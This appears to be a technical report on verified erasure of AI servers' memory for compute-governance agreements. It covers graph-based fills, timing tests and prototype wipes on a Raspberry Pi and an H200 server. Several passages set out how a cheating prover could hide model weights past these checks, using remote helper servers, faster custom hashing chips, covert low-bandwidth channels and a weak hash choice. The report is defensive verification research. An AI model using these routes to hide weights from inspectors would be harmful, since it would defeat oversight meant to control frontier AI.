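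The lower value of M′ applies to what Bursuc and colleagues call a graph-restricted cheater. This cheater can compress, split or combine labels in any way, but it never guesses, meaning that it makes only hash queries that correspond to real labels and gives only correct answers. In this case w₀ = w, so M bits count only as the number of whole labels that fit in them. A cheater that uses 10% of the memory for hidden data then passes each round with probability at most about 90%.

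Bursuc and colleagues consider a 100 KB device that might hide 6 KB of malware. Its memory holds 3,200 labels of 256 bits each, and after 112 rounds a device hiding that much malware has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. The figure of 112 rounds is correct for 6 KB, but the paper's stated value of M leaves only 5 KB for malware, which would require 135 rounds.

If the bound has to cover every possible cheater, then w₀ = w − log₂ m − log₂ q. This subtraction has little effect on the second term but a large effect on M′. The HBM of a GB300 tray holds 36 billion labels of 256 bits, so log₂ m is about 35, and with q = 40,900, log₂ q is about 15. Every 206 bits the cheater stores then count as one 256-bit label, so the bound reaches 1 when the cheater uses about 80% of the memory. Beyond that point, more rounds do not lower the bound. The theorem therefore does not rule out an unrestricted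 cheater hiding about 227 GB in each tray, enough for a 450-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

No known attack hides data in this way. The gap comes from the proof, which is a more elaborate version of the counting argument for random fills. If the device uses a label that it has not computed, the information must have come from its M bits of memory. If it could do this for more than M / w labels, its memory contents would give a description of the random oracle shorter than the oracle's random outputs, which is almost always impossible. For an unrestricted cheater, the description must also include a pointer for each label, recording which of up to m × q hash queries revealed it. Each pointer takes log₂ m + log₂ q bits, which explains the subtraction. A graph-restricted cheater makes only meaningful queries, so the description doesn't need these pointers.

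Bursuc and colleagues consider the restricted cheater plausible and leave closing the gap to future work. The restriction excludes only guesses, and guessing a 256-bit label almost never succeeds, so the smaller M′ is probably close to correct. But an agreement that uses it depends on a judgement about cheaters as well as the assumption that the hash function behaves like a random oracle.

Longer labels would shrink the gap without a new proof. With 1,024-bit labels, the subtraction is about 5% of the memory instead of 20%. But many hash functions would be unsuitable because they produce long outputs by stretching a short internal state, which a cheater could store in place of the label.

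### Building the graph inside the memory

A graph with the right paths is useless for a wipe if the prover needs twice the memory to compute its labels. The proof would not cover the extra memory, which could hold hidden data before and after the computation. Bursuc and colleagues therefore look for graphs that the prover can label in place, using only the memory the final labels occupy plus room for a few more.

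The construction starts with a single node and repeatedly doubles the graph. Each step places a connector between two copies of the previous graph. A connector is a network that can link any selection of its inputs to any equally large selection of its outputs, in any pairing, along paths that never meet. To separate the two copies, a cheater must store one label for each path it blocks. If the second copy has 2^k labels to store, the finished graph is (2^k, 2^k)-depth-robust. The cheater therefore gains nothing by keeping labels from the scaffolding instead of the robust ones.

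The connectors are butterfly graphs, which have the pattern of crossing edges used in the fast Fourier transform. Each step computes two new labels from two old ones and can overwrite the old pair. The prover labels the first copy, passes the labels through the connector in the same memory, and then writes the second copy's labels over them. For a memory whose size is not a power of two, Bursuc and colleagues combine two graphs and keep only some of the labels of one. The prover computes the partly kept graph first, so the other can use the freed space.

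In Bursuc and colleagues' prototype, the program and its working values took up 3.4 KB that the labels could not overwrite. A desktop computer simulated the erasure of 32 KB in a quarter of a second. The hash function can matter more than the graph. On one microcontroller, Gil-Pons and colleagues found that the code for BLAKE3, the fastest hash function they tested in software, took 21 KB, compared with 1 KB for SHA-256. These amounts are negligible compared with a server's operating system and drivers.

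### The cost of a stored label

To store 2^k labels, the prover must compute (k² + k + 3) × 2^(k+1) − 2 hashes, or almost exactly 2(k² + k + 3) per stored label. One graph covering 130 GiB requires about 2,100 hashes per stored label; samdorey calculates 2,084.

Such a large graph is also far more robust than necessary. Bursuc and colleagues prove that separate graphs side by side are as robust as a single one with the same γ, so the prover can divide its memory into chunks that each need only enough labels for γ to exceed q. The times in the table are for the processor that computes 40.9 million hashes a second.

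| Stored labels per chunk (also γ) | Hashes per stored label | Time to regenerate a missing label |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46 | 0.4 microseconds |
| 1,024 | 226 | 25 microseconds |
| 65,536 | 550 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| 1,048,576 | 846 | 26 milliseconds |
| 4.3 billion | 2,118 | 105 seconds |

A shorter timeout saves work because it allows smaller chunks. Larger chunks widen the safety margin for fairly little extra computing. Going from 65,536 labels per chunk to about a million increases the computing needed for the fill by only 54%, but a cheater would then need hardware 26 times as fast as the tested processor, instead of 1.6 times, to beat a one-millisecond timeout. The extra computing seems well worth it because the verifier can never be certain what hardware the prover has.

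Chunks also reduce the verifier's work. To check an answer, the verifier has to compute the label itself and all the scaffolding that leads to it. This means repeating nearly the whole fill if there is a single graph, but with chunks, as samdorey notes, the verifier can skip those it won't challenge, and it can do the calculation in advance because it chooses both the seed and the challenges. A chunk of 65,536 labels takes 36 million hashes, slightly less than a second on the same processor, so seven hundred challenges in different chunks would take about ten minutes.

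### Proofs of space

Cryptographers developed many of these methods for proofs of space, in which a prover shows that it has set aside a large amount of storage. Pietrzak (2018) describes proofs of space as a replacement for the wasteful computing that secures Bitcoin, and names Spacemint and the Chia network as examples. A participant fills a disk with labels from a graph and answers challenges about them. Bursuc and colleagues adapted part of their security proof from Pietrzak's work.

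Ren and Devadas distinguish proofs of transient space, which show that the prover used the space once, from proofs of persistent space, which let the verifier check repeatedly that the data is still there. Proofs of erasure are closer to the transient kind, since completely filling the memory once is enough to destroy what was in it. They also resemble memory-hard functions, which protect stored passwords by making each guess use a lot of memory.

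The main difference is how much memory the prover may leave unproven. A blockchain participant with 10 TB of disk can prove that it has set aside 8 TB, and the contents of the other 2 TB don't matter. In a wipe, a hidden model would be in the unproven part. Bursuc and colleagues note that the existing proofs of space need memory of the order of m log m to prove the storage of m labels, so a large part of the machine would remain unproven. Some proofs can leave far more unproven. According to Ren and Devadas, the only earlier scheme for persistent space had a gap of 2 × 256 × 25.3 × log N, where N is the amount of space. With base-2 logarithms and four billion labels, the proof would cover about one part in 415,000.

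Ren and Devadas made the gap for transient space as small as desired by using graphs built from stacked expanders, which are sparse networks where every small group of nodes has many neighbours. For persistent space, they could prove a large penalty only for a cheater that keeps less than a constant share of the data, such as a third.

One advantage that proofs of space could bring to a wipe is that the verifier needs little memory or computing to check the prover's answers, whereas the verifier in Bursuc and colleagues' protocol has to recompute the labels. The prover usually commits to all its labels in a tree of hashes and sends a short branch of the tree with each answer. But it has to store the tree or rebuild parts of it, and in a wipe both the extra space and the extra time weaken the proof.

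## Telling local memory from remote memory by response time

A graph-based fill stops the prover from recomputing data it has deleted, but not from fetching that data from another machine. A correct answer therefore shows only that some machine held the block. The response time might show whether that machine was the server itself, because fetching a block from another machine takes longer than reading it from the server's own memory.

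Trujillo-Rasua proves that no protocol can resist a helper arbitrarily close to the verifier. In the proof, the prover gives the helper its secret keys, and the helper then sends every message the prover would have sent, at the same times. The verifier sees an identical conversation, although the prover has erased nothing.

A time limit on answers can rule out help from distant machines. If signals travel at speed c and the answer arrives within a time Δ of the challenge, the machine that sent it is at most c × Δ / 2 away. At the speed of light, a limit of one microsecond allows a distance of 150 metres, enough to include a whole data hall. Excluding a rack ten metres away on distance alone would require a limit of 67 nanoseconds, which is less time than a server typically needs to read its own memory. Practical tests therefore rely on the much longer delays that storage chips, buses and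 network adapters add. Those delays depend on the equipment, which in a data centre belongs to the prover.

### RAM and flash on a phone

*Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms* (Jakobsson and Johansson, 2010) proposed a timed test for smartphones called memory-printing. The phone moves the contents of its free RAM to flash storage and fills the space with pseudorandom data. It then goes through the RAM in a scrambled order, 32 bits at a time, and combines each value with one from a location that depends on the result of the previous step, so the phone cannot look up the values in advance. Finally, it computes a keyed hash of the whole memory. Malware that stays in RAM displaces some of the data and has to keep it somewhere slower.

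For the Android G1, a phone with 128 MB of RAM, Jakobsson and Johansson put a RAM access at 20 ns. Flash takes about 1 microsecond to read and 2 to write, plus 2 milliseconds whenever the phone has to erase a block first. The scrambled order prevents one flash read from serving several steps. Malware gains little by displacing only one byte. If it uses the phone's address-translation hardware to redirect that byte to flash, access to 1,024 words becomes slower. If it rewrites the test program to check for that address, every step needs an extra comparison.

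Malware could also send the whole task to a faster computer. The verifier therefore changes the key often and expects intermediate results, so the outside computer needs a wireless round trip for every new key. Jakobsson and Johansson considered 14 milliseconds, over local Wi-Fi, the shortest possible round trip.

If the verifier or the mobile network's base station ran the clock, variations in network delay would blur the measurement. Jakobsson and Johansson suggest using the SIM card as the clock instead. The card would count in a loop while it waited for each intermediate result, then send the authenticated counts to the verifier. This requires a modified card, since programs on a standard Java card run only while they process a command. They built a close variant of the test on a development board with 256 MB of RAM. They estimated that a run would take one to a few minutes, but did not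 measure how often the test would catch malware.

### Code running on a GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) used timing to check what code an Nvidia A100 GPU was running. A program on the GPU computes a checksum of its own code from a random starting value supplied by the verifier. The program keeps all the GPU's processors and registers busy, so an attacker who adds instructions either changes the checksum or delays it. The clock runs in an SGX enclave, a protected area of the server's Intel processor. Only the PCIe bus, with a delay of about 500 ns, lies between the clock and the GPU.

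Over 100 runs, the unmodified program took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 496.4 milliseconds, and expect a false alarm in about one in 200 runs of the unmodified program. When they added one idle instruction to the program's 428-instruction loop, the shortest run took 496.6 milliseconds, so the test caught even this minimal change, though by only 0.2 milliseconds.

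This version left out a defence that the design needs, in which the program rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. Without it, an attacker could run altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy. With the rewriting switched on, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, leaving idle time that an attacker could use. Adding an inner loop restored full speed, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes to compute the correct checksum on an ordinary processor.

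SAGE's checksum covers at most 2 MB of the A100's 40 GB of memory, and it was not designed to test the rest. SAGE also relies on the hardware and firmware being trustworthy. In an agreement between states, the verifier would also have to trust a clock inside an Intel chip that the prover owns.

An attacker could forward the starting value to a faster GPU. For GPUs in the same server, Ivanov and colleagues propose checking the most powerful one first. For GPUs in other servers, they rely on the network delay to reveal the forwarding, and they recommend adjusting the length of the run until the allowance for normal variation is smaller than that delay. In their experiment, the allowance was 2.3 milliseconds, more than a thousand times the one or two microseconds Cankaya gives for a round trip between servers.

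### On-chip and off-chip memory

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, placed the clock outside the tested machine. Their algorithm, MULTIPASS, builds on a proof from Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*. It turns the contents of memory, the words v₀ to v_d, into a polynomial:

H = Σ (v_i ⊕ s_i) · xⁱ mod p

Here p is a prime number and x is a random value that the verifier chooses. The operation ⊕ flips the bits of v_i wherever the mask s_i contains a one. The device computes each mask as needed from k more random values that the verifier sends. It evaluates the polynomial by Horner's rule, repeatedly multiplying a running total by x and adding the next masked word, so no step can begin before the previous one has finished.

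Gligor and Woo proved that, in a detailed model of a processor, computing a correct result requires at least k + 22 words of working memory and (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles, except with a probability of at most 3/p. The bound holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power and does not need a hash function that behaves like a random oracle.

Doku and Dinda tested the method on 192 KB of fast on-chip memory in a RockPro64, a small single-board computer. The board went through this memory 500 times in a scrambled order. Malware that occupies even one word has to fetch the original word from slower memory in every pass and then restore itself. A Raspberry Pi Pico, a separate microcontroller connected by a serial cable, timed the whole run.

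Clean runs took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Moving one word per pass to off-chip DRAM added about 4 milliseconds, and moving it to a faster area reserved for input and output added about 1 millisecond. The serial link's timing noise was several microseconds, so Doku and Dinda needed hundreds of passes to make the difference clear. They ran each case 50 times and applied three statistical rules, none of which missed an attack. At 95% confidence, 50 detections out of 50 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 6%. One of the rules is designed to flag the outermost 5% of clean timings, so it would raise false alarms in regular use, although none were reported in these tests.

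The extra 4 milliseconds are only 0.04% of the running time. A processor running 0.05% faster than the verifier assumed would hide them. Doku and Dinda exclude this by requiring a fixed clock frequency and assuming that the attacker cannot modify the hardware. A state that owns the server could change the clock frequency and modify the hardware, so inspectors would have to check the processor and its clock.

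The method is also slow. One pass over the board's 4 GB of DRAM took 29 minutes on a single core, and at that rate a terabyte would take almost five days. Server processors are faster, and the verifier could give each core a separate part of the memory, but splitting the work on a single polynomial among cores would require changing the test.

### A GPU's memory and its server's memory

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test for AI servers. The experiment tried four ways to infer from response times how much a GPU was being used. Three give the GPU a continuous stream of calculations and measure how much other work slows those calculations. The fourth checks whether data is still in the GPU's own HBM.

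The verifier first loads a large block of random data into HBM. At a random moment within the next two minutes, it sends new random values. The GPU has to process them together with the stored data, using the memory-hard function Argon2id, and return one short hash. If the data has moved to the server's main memory, the GPU must read it over PCIe, which has much lower bandwidth than HBM.

In 550 tests on an H100 with a 60 GB block, the response times for HBM and main memory differed by more than 350 milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues could therefore still tell the two apart over a network with a delay of about 25 milliseconds. They also ran language models on the GPU during the test. A 72-billion-parameter model needed 48 GB and did not fit beside the test data in the GPU's 96 GB, so part of the data spilled into main memory and the response arrived noticeably later. The check used little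 extra power and barely slowed the models that did fit.

This test would leave too much memory free to serve as a wipe, because the 36 GB outside the block could store a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The large gap in response time also depends on displacing a lot of data. Monfared and colleagues estimate the delay as the amount of displaced data divided by the speed of the PCIe connection. If 60 GB causes a delay of 350 milliseconds, 100 MB would cause a delay of only about 0.6 milliseconds, which ordinary variations in network delay could hide.

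Monfared and colleagues did not test data held in another server. They give no error rates and describe their measurements as indicators rather than proofs. To detect outsourcing, they suggest a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences between GPU models. An identical GPU elsewhere would produce the same fingerprint, and they accept this in their threat model. But a large AI cluster contains thousands of identical GPUs, which the verifier of a wipe most needs to rule out as helpers.

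### Why the clock has to be close

Memory-printing and MULTIPASS make a small delay measurable by repeating it. If every step depends on the one before, a prover that fetches missing data from elsewhere must wait for each fetch in turn, and the total delay can reach milliseconds. The H100 test gets a similar effect by moving gigabytes of data. All three tests work only if the prover's machine answers the challenge itself.

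The prover could instead forward the whole challenge to a machine that holds a complete copy of the data. This helper reads its own memory at full speed, so the only extra delay is one round trip. If the helper were an identical GPU in a nearby server, the 350 milliseconds that Monfared and colleagues measured would shrink to microseconds. Frequent new keys require more trips, as in memory-printing, but each trip between servers adds only a microsecond or two.

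Averaging many answers does not make a distant clock good enough. If each measurement varies randomly by 1 millisecond, the verifier needs about nine million questions before a constant extra microsecond stands out by three standard deviations. With a round trip of 25 milliseconds, asking them one after another would take more than two and a half days, and gradual drift in the network delay could ruin the result. With a clock whose readings vary by 100 nanoseconds, the verifier could detect the same extra microsecond from a single answer.

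A prover that forwards only the questions it cannot answer is harder to catch. If it has discarded 1% of the fill, 99 answers in 100 arrive in the normal time and the average response time rises by only 10 ns, so the verifier has to judge each response time separately. The verifier should also wait for each answer before asking the next question, because a prover that received a thousand questions together could fetch all the missing blocks in parallel and hide most of the delay.

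### The delay budget

In June 2026, Cankaya estimated how much longer remote memory takes to respond than local memory. The estimate for memory on another server assumes remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network adapters read a server's memory without involving its main processor.

| What contributes to the delay | Estimate | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the server's own DRAM | 70–200 ns | A study of memory access times |
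| Variation in the timing at the server's network adapter | Tens to low hundreds of ns | A PCIe benchmark with 99.9% of results within 80 ns |
| Round trip to another server's DRAM | 1,000–2,000 ns | Adapter figures of under 800 ns and 1,300 ns |
| Read from a very fast SSD | 3,000–6,000 ns | An Intel product brief |

Measurements on a programmable chip support the lower end of the DRAM range. In the favourable case, where the right row of memory was already open, a read took 73 ns from ordinary DRAM and 107 ns from HBM. HBM can deliver much more data per second, but it does not return the first data any sooner.

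Cankaya concludes that the extra delay of a remote read is about ten times the timing noise. This assumes the verifier's clock is at the server's network port and the software bypasses the operating system, whose delays vary more. With 200 ns of noise and a remote read of 1,000 ns, the ratio is only five. That might still be enough to tell local from remote memory, but the estimate combines figures for separate components, and the complete test could behave differently. Cankaya knew of no demonstration in which a timing probe anywhere on the network had distinguished DRAM or HBM in one server from the same kind of memory in another.

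Even if the estimates are correct, response time cannot show that an answer came from the server's own SSD. Reading another server's DRAM takes less time than reading the local SSD, so any timeout long enough for the SSD read also gives the prover time to fetch the answer remotely. The one-millisecond timeout in samdorey's tests limits recomputation, but it leaves time for at least 500 remote reads and so does not rule out remote memory.

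The prover may also be able to make remote reads faster. A signal needs only about 100 ns to cross ten metres of optical fibre and return, so most of the 1,000 to 2,000 ns comes from today's adapters and protocols. A state could build faster ones, and the extra delay might then be too small to distinguish from normal variation. The prover could also supply an unusually slow server when the verifier measures normal response times, then use a faster one during the test. The verifier would therefore need to choose the reference machine itself and inspect the network hardware.

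Cankaya groups memory into response-time domains, each containing locations whose delays are too similar for the clock to separate. A rack whose accelerators share Nvidia's fast NVLink connections might be one such domain. If the verifier fills the entire domain at once, the prover gains nothing by moving data around inside it. The clock then only has to detect help from outside the domain, so the verifier doesn't have to distinguish every server from every other. Cankaya expects one probe per domain to cost far less than the hardware it checks. Putting a probe in every server would be expensive, but a coarser test might need only small changes to the network monitors already planned for the data centre.

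### Cutting the cables instead

Physically disconnecting the server from other machines removes the need to measure response times to the microsecond. Without a cable, the prover cannot fetch the data from another machine or forward the challenge to one, however fast its network adapters are. The test can then cover SSDs as well. Only a seeded fill still needs a timeout, to prevent the prover from recomputing the data instead of storing it, and this timeout can be many milliseconds if the graph is large enough.

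Inspectors must make sure that the one remaining cable leads only to the verifier's equipment, and must also consider hidden channels, such as radio or power-line signals. Cankaya thinks keeping such channels below about a kilobit per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, receiving a 256-bit block takes a quarter of a second, so a timeout of a tenth of a second would be short enough. Moving 500 GB of weights out of the machine at that speed would take more than 120 years. But Kazana's pyramid protocol sets no tight timeout, and even this slow channel could carry its short messages to a helper in well under a second.

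In Cankaya's design, a monitored boundary can surround a whole pod of servers, with sensors for radio signals and continuous checks on the cabling. If the prover fills all the pod's memory at the same time, inspectors may be able to leave the pod's internal network connected and cut only the links that cross the boundary. They would still have to find all of those links, and the prover would have to stop any work that depends on them.

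Timing would be more useful for checking a machine that has to stay connected and in service. A full wipe stops the machine's normal work anyway, so inspectors who can reach the cables have little reason to rely on an undemonstrated timing test instead of disconnecting the machine.

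## The Amodo Design tests on a Raspberry Pi and an H200 server

Before 2025, only a few teams had run an erasure protocol on real hardware. Gil-Pons and colleagues then became the first to compare several protocols on the same machines, using microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory to erase. In 2026, Amodo Design, an engineering firm in Sheffield, tried a graph-based fill on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and then on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators.

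### Seven protocols on three microcontrollers

Gil-Pons and colleagues used three Texas Instruments boards. The 16 MHz board has a circuit for AES encryption, the 48 MHz board has circuits for AES and the hash function SHA-256, and the 25 MHz board has neither. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier, connected by Bluetooth. The table gives the total time for each protocol, including the check, using the fastest hash function for each board.

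| Protocol | 25 MHz, 2 KB | 16 MHz, 2 KB | 48 MHz, 8 KB | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s | All, but no formal proof |
| Karame and Li (a 2015 refinement of it) | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s | All, but no formal proof |
| Pyramid | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s | All |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s | 1/32 |
| Random fill with timed rounds | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s | 90% |
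| Large graph | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s | 90% |
| Lightweight graph | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s | 90% |

No protocol was fastest on every board. Perito and Tsudik's protocol, which sends all the data that fills the memory, was among the fastest on the two slower boards. On the 48 MHz board, it took about ten times as long as on those boards for four times the data. Gil-Pons and colleagues attribute this to the board's newer Bluetooth module, which passes each message through more layers of software. The pyramid did well even though its work grows with the square of the memory size, because 8 KB is so little memory.

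The choice of hash function affected speed as much as the choice of protocol did. Filling 8 KB using the large graph took 60 seconds with Ascon, a hash function designed for small devices, and 2.1 seconds with the SHA-256 circuit.

For large memories and strong security, Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend the lightweight graph if communication is slow and the random fill if it is fast. The processor's clock speed did not affect this recommendation. They extrapolated the ranking from a few kilobytes, so it is weak evidence about terabytes, but the designer of a server wipe must also choose between sending the fill and computing it.

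The experiment did not attempt a complete wipe. Each program erased only a fixed block of 2 to 8 KB, on boards with between 138 and 440 KB of memory. By the formula for the random fill, raising the guarantee from 90% to 99% would take nearly 700 timed rounds instead of 71. The longer test would take about a minute on the 48 MHz board.

### Getting past the operating system

An ordinary program cannot overwrite all of a computer's memory. The operating system gives it virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations in blocks called pages. When the RAM is full, the system moves some pages to disk. If a program writes 2 GB of fill, part of it could therefore end up on disk while other data stays in RAM.

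The Linux file /dev/mem gives programs access to physical memory, but most standard versions of Linux disable it because malware can abuse it. samdorey found that even with the file enabled, Linux could pause the wiping program, move its pages or terminate it. The solution was to build the program into the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the machine, and to remove almost everything else.

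The test machine was a Raspberry Pi 5 with 2 GB of RAM and an SSD. Its stripped-down Linux had no display drivers, so the engineers followed its progress over a serial cable. The Pi booted from the network instead of a memory card, so they could load each new version by rebooting. The wiping program and the verifier used the same code for the graph and the hashes, so both would compute the same labels.

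The first working version wiped more than 1,900 MB of RAM and all of the SSD except any capacity hidden from the computer. This left at most about 150 MB of RAM, or 7%, for the system and the program. The hardest part was deciding which addresses not to wipe, since a mistake could crash the machine.

samdorey then made the program faster and reduced its working space. Before computing a label, the program writes the node's number and list of parents into the place reserved for that label, and the label then overwrites them. It also spreads the work over several processor cores and uses instructions that perform the same operation on several values at once. The Pi's graphics processor shares the main RAM, so it needed no separate wipe.

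A larger operating system is acceptable on a server, since 150 MB is only 0.015% of a terabyte. But the server also needs drivers for its accelerators, and samdorey had not yet minimized those drivers.

### Hash functions for the H200 server

The server had a 32-core AMD EPYC 9335 processor and H200 NVL accelerators. samdorey compared hash functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, shorter than most are designed for, because each label is the hash of a few earlier ones. BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice on the accelerator. On the main processor, SipHash and Dual-AES-PRF were faster than BLAKE3 and SHA. samdorey chose BLAKE3 for HBM and Dual-AES-PRF for DRAM and SSDs.

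Dual-AES-PRF needs closer examination because it is a pseudorandom function. Its outputs look random only to someone without its key, and the prover has the key during a wipe. samdorey argues that the graph and the timed challenges make a cryptographically strong hash unnecessary as long as the function behaves like a random oracle, but that is a very demanding condition.

The function uses CBC-MAC, a way of chaining AES encryptions together. Anyone with the key can run AES backwards, so with plain CBC-MAC, a prover who has the output and all but 16 bytes of the input can calculate the missing bytes directly. The proof by Bursuc and colleagues relies on a random oracle, which allows no such shortcut. A cheater may not be able to use the shortcut to save memory in this particular graph, but a cryptographer should check before anyone relies on the published times, because replacing the function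 with a stronger one would make the fill slower.

### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

samdorey first calculated the time for a single graph covering 130 GiB. This much memory holds about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes. Each stored label requires 2,084 hashes, including the scaffolding, for a total of 9.1 trillion. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second, the fill would take about 61 hours.

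Splitting the memory into chunks reduces the work. The processor computes 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for an answer. The graph's design requires the number of labels in a chunk to be a power of two, so samdorey rounded up to 65,536. Each chunk takes up 2 MiB, so 130 GiB contains 66,560 chunks. The chunks do not depend on one another, so different cores can fill them at the same time.

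| Method for 130 GiB | Hashes per stored label | Calculated time |
|---|---|---|
| One graph, one thread | 2,084 | 61 hours |
| Chunks, one thread | 550 | 16 hours |
| Chunks, 32 threads | 550 | 31 minutes |

The last two rows are calculated from the size of the graphs, assuming that one thread computes 40.9 million hashes a second and that 32 threads are 32 times as fast. Under these assumptions, parallel work saves much more time than the smaller graphs do. Small chunks also need less working space per thread, which leaves less memory unwiped.

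On the accelerator, samdorey used chunks of 32,768 labels and had several threads work on each graph. samdorey timed the chunked fill on the H200 server and scaled the results to the memory of a GB200 tray, from the generation before the GB300. The estimated total was 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes, excluding the drives.

The 43-minute figure for a GB200 tray is an extrapolation from timings measured on the H200 server, which has different hardware. According to NVIDIA, a GB200 tray has two Grace processors and four Blackwell accelerators. Grace is an Arm design, and its cores may not compute AES at the same speed as AMD's. The tray has about a terabyte of DRAM, as a GB300 tray does. Filling it in 43 minutes takes 6.7 billion hashes a second, five times what 32 threads produce at 40.9 million each. At the 32-thread rate, filling the DRAM alone would take 3.6 hours. The optimised program may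 well hash several chunks at once on each thread, and the two Grace processors have 144 cores in total, so 43 minutes is possible, but only a timed run on a GB200 tray can confirm it.

The post gives corrected times. The original calculation left out part of the requirement that only robust labels may fill the memory. Some early labels in a graph take very few hashes to recompute, so a cheater could discard them and still answer in time. Storing only robust labels takes more hashing, so the correction made the wipe slower, but without it the wipe would not have been secure.

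The corrected time also weakens the reason for choosing a seeded fill. samdorey rejected sending the data because filling a whole rack would take hours, but most of that data would go to the drives, which are not included in the 43 minutes. Without the drives, a 400 Gb/s link fills a GB300 rack in 12 minutes. Computing the fill is faster only when one link has to serve about four racks or more, although it also means the verifier does not have to install fast equipment at the site.

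Some proposals need much shorter wipes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, to erase new checkpoints before a developer can finish uploading them to other servers. A 43-minute fill is roughly ten times too slow for that.

### The drives

samdorey tested the drive fill on a 1 TB SSD with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second. It reached that speed for the first 12 GiB, then dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB a second. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB a second. At that rate, the 15 TB in a GB200 tray would take more than 24 hours.

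The sudden drop is typical of consumer drives, which first write to a small, fast cache and slow down when it is full. samdorey puts this cache at about 30 GB on most 1 TB drives. Data-centre drives usually have no such cache, and manufacturers commonly rate them at several gigabytes a second for long writes. The 24-hour figure is also based on the server filling one drive after another. NVIDIA lists the 15 TB as four 3.84 TB drives in a RAID 0 array, which spreads data over all four and so writes to them in parallel by default.

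| Sustained speed of each drive | Four drives in turn | Four drives at once |
|---|---|---|
| 160 MiB/s (measured by samdorey) | 25 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 1 GB/s | 4.3 hours | 64 minutes |
| 2 GB/s | 2.1 hours | 32 minutes |
| 4 GB/s | 64 minutes | 16 minutes |

These times cover only writing, and the labels also have to be computed. The four drives hold about 15 times as much as the tray's DRAM, so if the processors need 43 minutes to compute the labels for the DRAM, they need about 11 hours for the drives. Even four drives as slow as samdorey's, written in parallel, could store the labels in less time than that, so hashing would be the bottleneck.

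samdorey's test probably did not show this limit because it did not involve the full calculation. Writing labels at 4,000 MB a second, with 550 hashes for each, would take 69 billion hashes a second, more than 50 times what 32 threads produce at the measured rate. The program may have prepared the data in advance or used less scaffolding. samdorey plans to test parallel writing and to have the accelerators help with the hashing if it becomes the bottleneck.

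Sending random data would avoid the hashing. A 400 Gb/s link can deliver 15 TB in about five minutes, so the drives' write speed would determine how long the fill takes. A verifier could therefore use a seed to fill HBM and DRAM, and send random data to fill the drives.

Drive capacity is also growing quickly. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists 18 trays for a GB200 rack, which makes 311 TB of flash including the boot drives. Amir (2026), in *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM*, describes a demonstration with 144 SSDs and 1.1 petabytes behind one such rack. At 2 GB a second each, those drives could fill in just over an hour, but the rack's main processors would take almost two days to compute enough labels to fill them.

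A slow drive also delays the rest of the machine. HBM and DRAM must stay full until the drives have passed their challenges, because otherwise the prover could move hidden data from a drive into memory that the verifier has already checked. If the drives take a day, the accelerators are idle for a day. Taking the drives out of the trays would avoid this delay, but the verifier would still have to account for the drives. samdorey asks how a data centre with separate storage might look.

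### A margin of 1.6

A cheater with hardware just over 1.6 times as fast as the tested processor could break the DRAM test, and the margin is that large partly by chance. samdorey's rule takes the next power of two, which leaves a safety factor anywhere between 1 and 2. If the processor had computed 65,000 hashes in a millisecond, the rule would have given the same chunk size with a margin of less than 1%.

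A newer server processor may be somewhat faster, though probably not by 60% on a single chain of AES operations. A chip designed for this calculation might be 60% faster, because general-purpose processors take several clock cycles for each round of AES and a custom design could shorten that delay. A state that wants to hide frontier models can pay for such a chip.

Pooling processors of the same speed does not speed up a single chain of hashes, but the limit in the published theorem applies to their combined hashes. With all 32 threads, the tested processor can compute 1.3 million hashes in a millisecond, 20 times the limit, so the theorem does not cover samdorey's settings even without outside help. Chunks of 2.1 million labels would restore the guarantee against this one processor but would require 69% more hashing. They would not be large enough if hashes from the accelerators or other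 servers also counted toward the limit, so the verifier would still need a proof that covers parallel hashing.

samdorey argues that using different hash functions for DRAM and HBM stops the accelerator from helping to recompute the processor's labels, and the other way round. In fact either device can compute both functions, and only their speeds differ. With 32,768 labels per chunk, the HBM test fails if any available device can compute BLAKE3 in less than about 30 nanoseconds per hash. A single processor core usually follows one chain of calculations faster than a single accelerator core does, so the main processor may be the greater threat to both tests. The verifier should measure each hash function on every type of device in the server.

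Larger chunks or a shorter timeout would widen the margin. Chunks of about a million labels would raise it to 26 for DRAM, but if the fill time grows in proportion to the hashing, the fill would take 66 to 74 minutes instead of 43. Shortening the timeout requires no extra hashing. At 100 microseconds, the tested processor could compute only 4,090 hashes, so the margin would be 16 with the existing chunks. samdorey calls one millisecond a safe overestimate, since reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and the network adds only microseconds. An honest prover will rarely miss that deadline, but the unneeded time also lets a cheater compute more hashes.

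### Why connected machines have to be filled together

A larger margin does not stop a prover from storing the missing labels on another server, which can return them within microseconds. A signal can travel through 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back in one millisecond, so the timeout cannot rule out a server in the next rack or even the next city.

Bursuc and colleagues assume in their proof that no outside helper can answer in time. With a one-millisecond limit, their argument therefore fails for a single server in a connected data centre. It can still work for a group of servers taken together if no machine outside the group can help.

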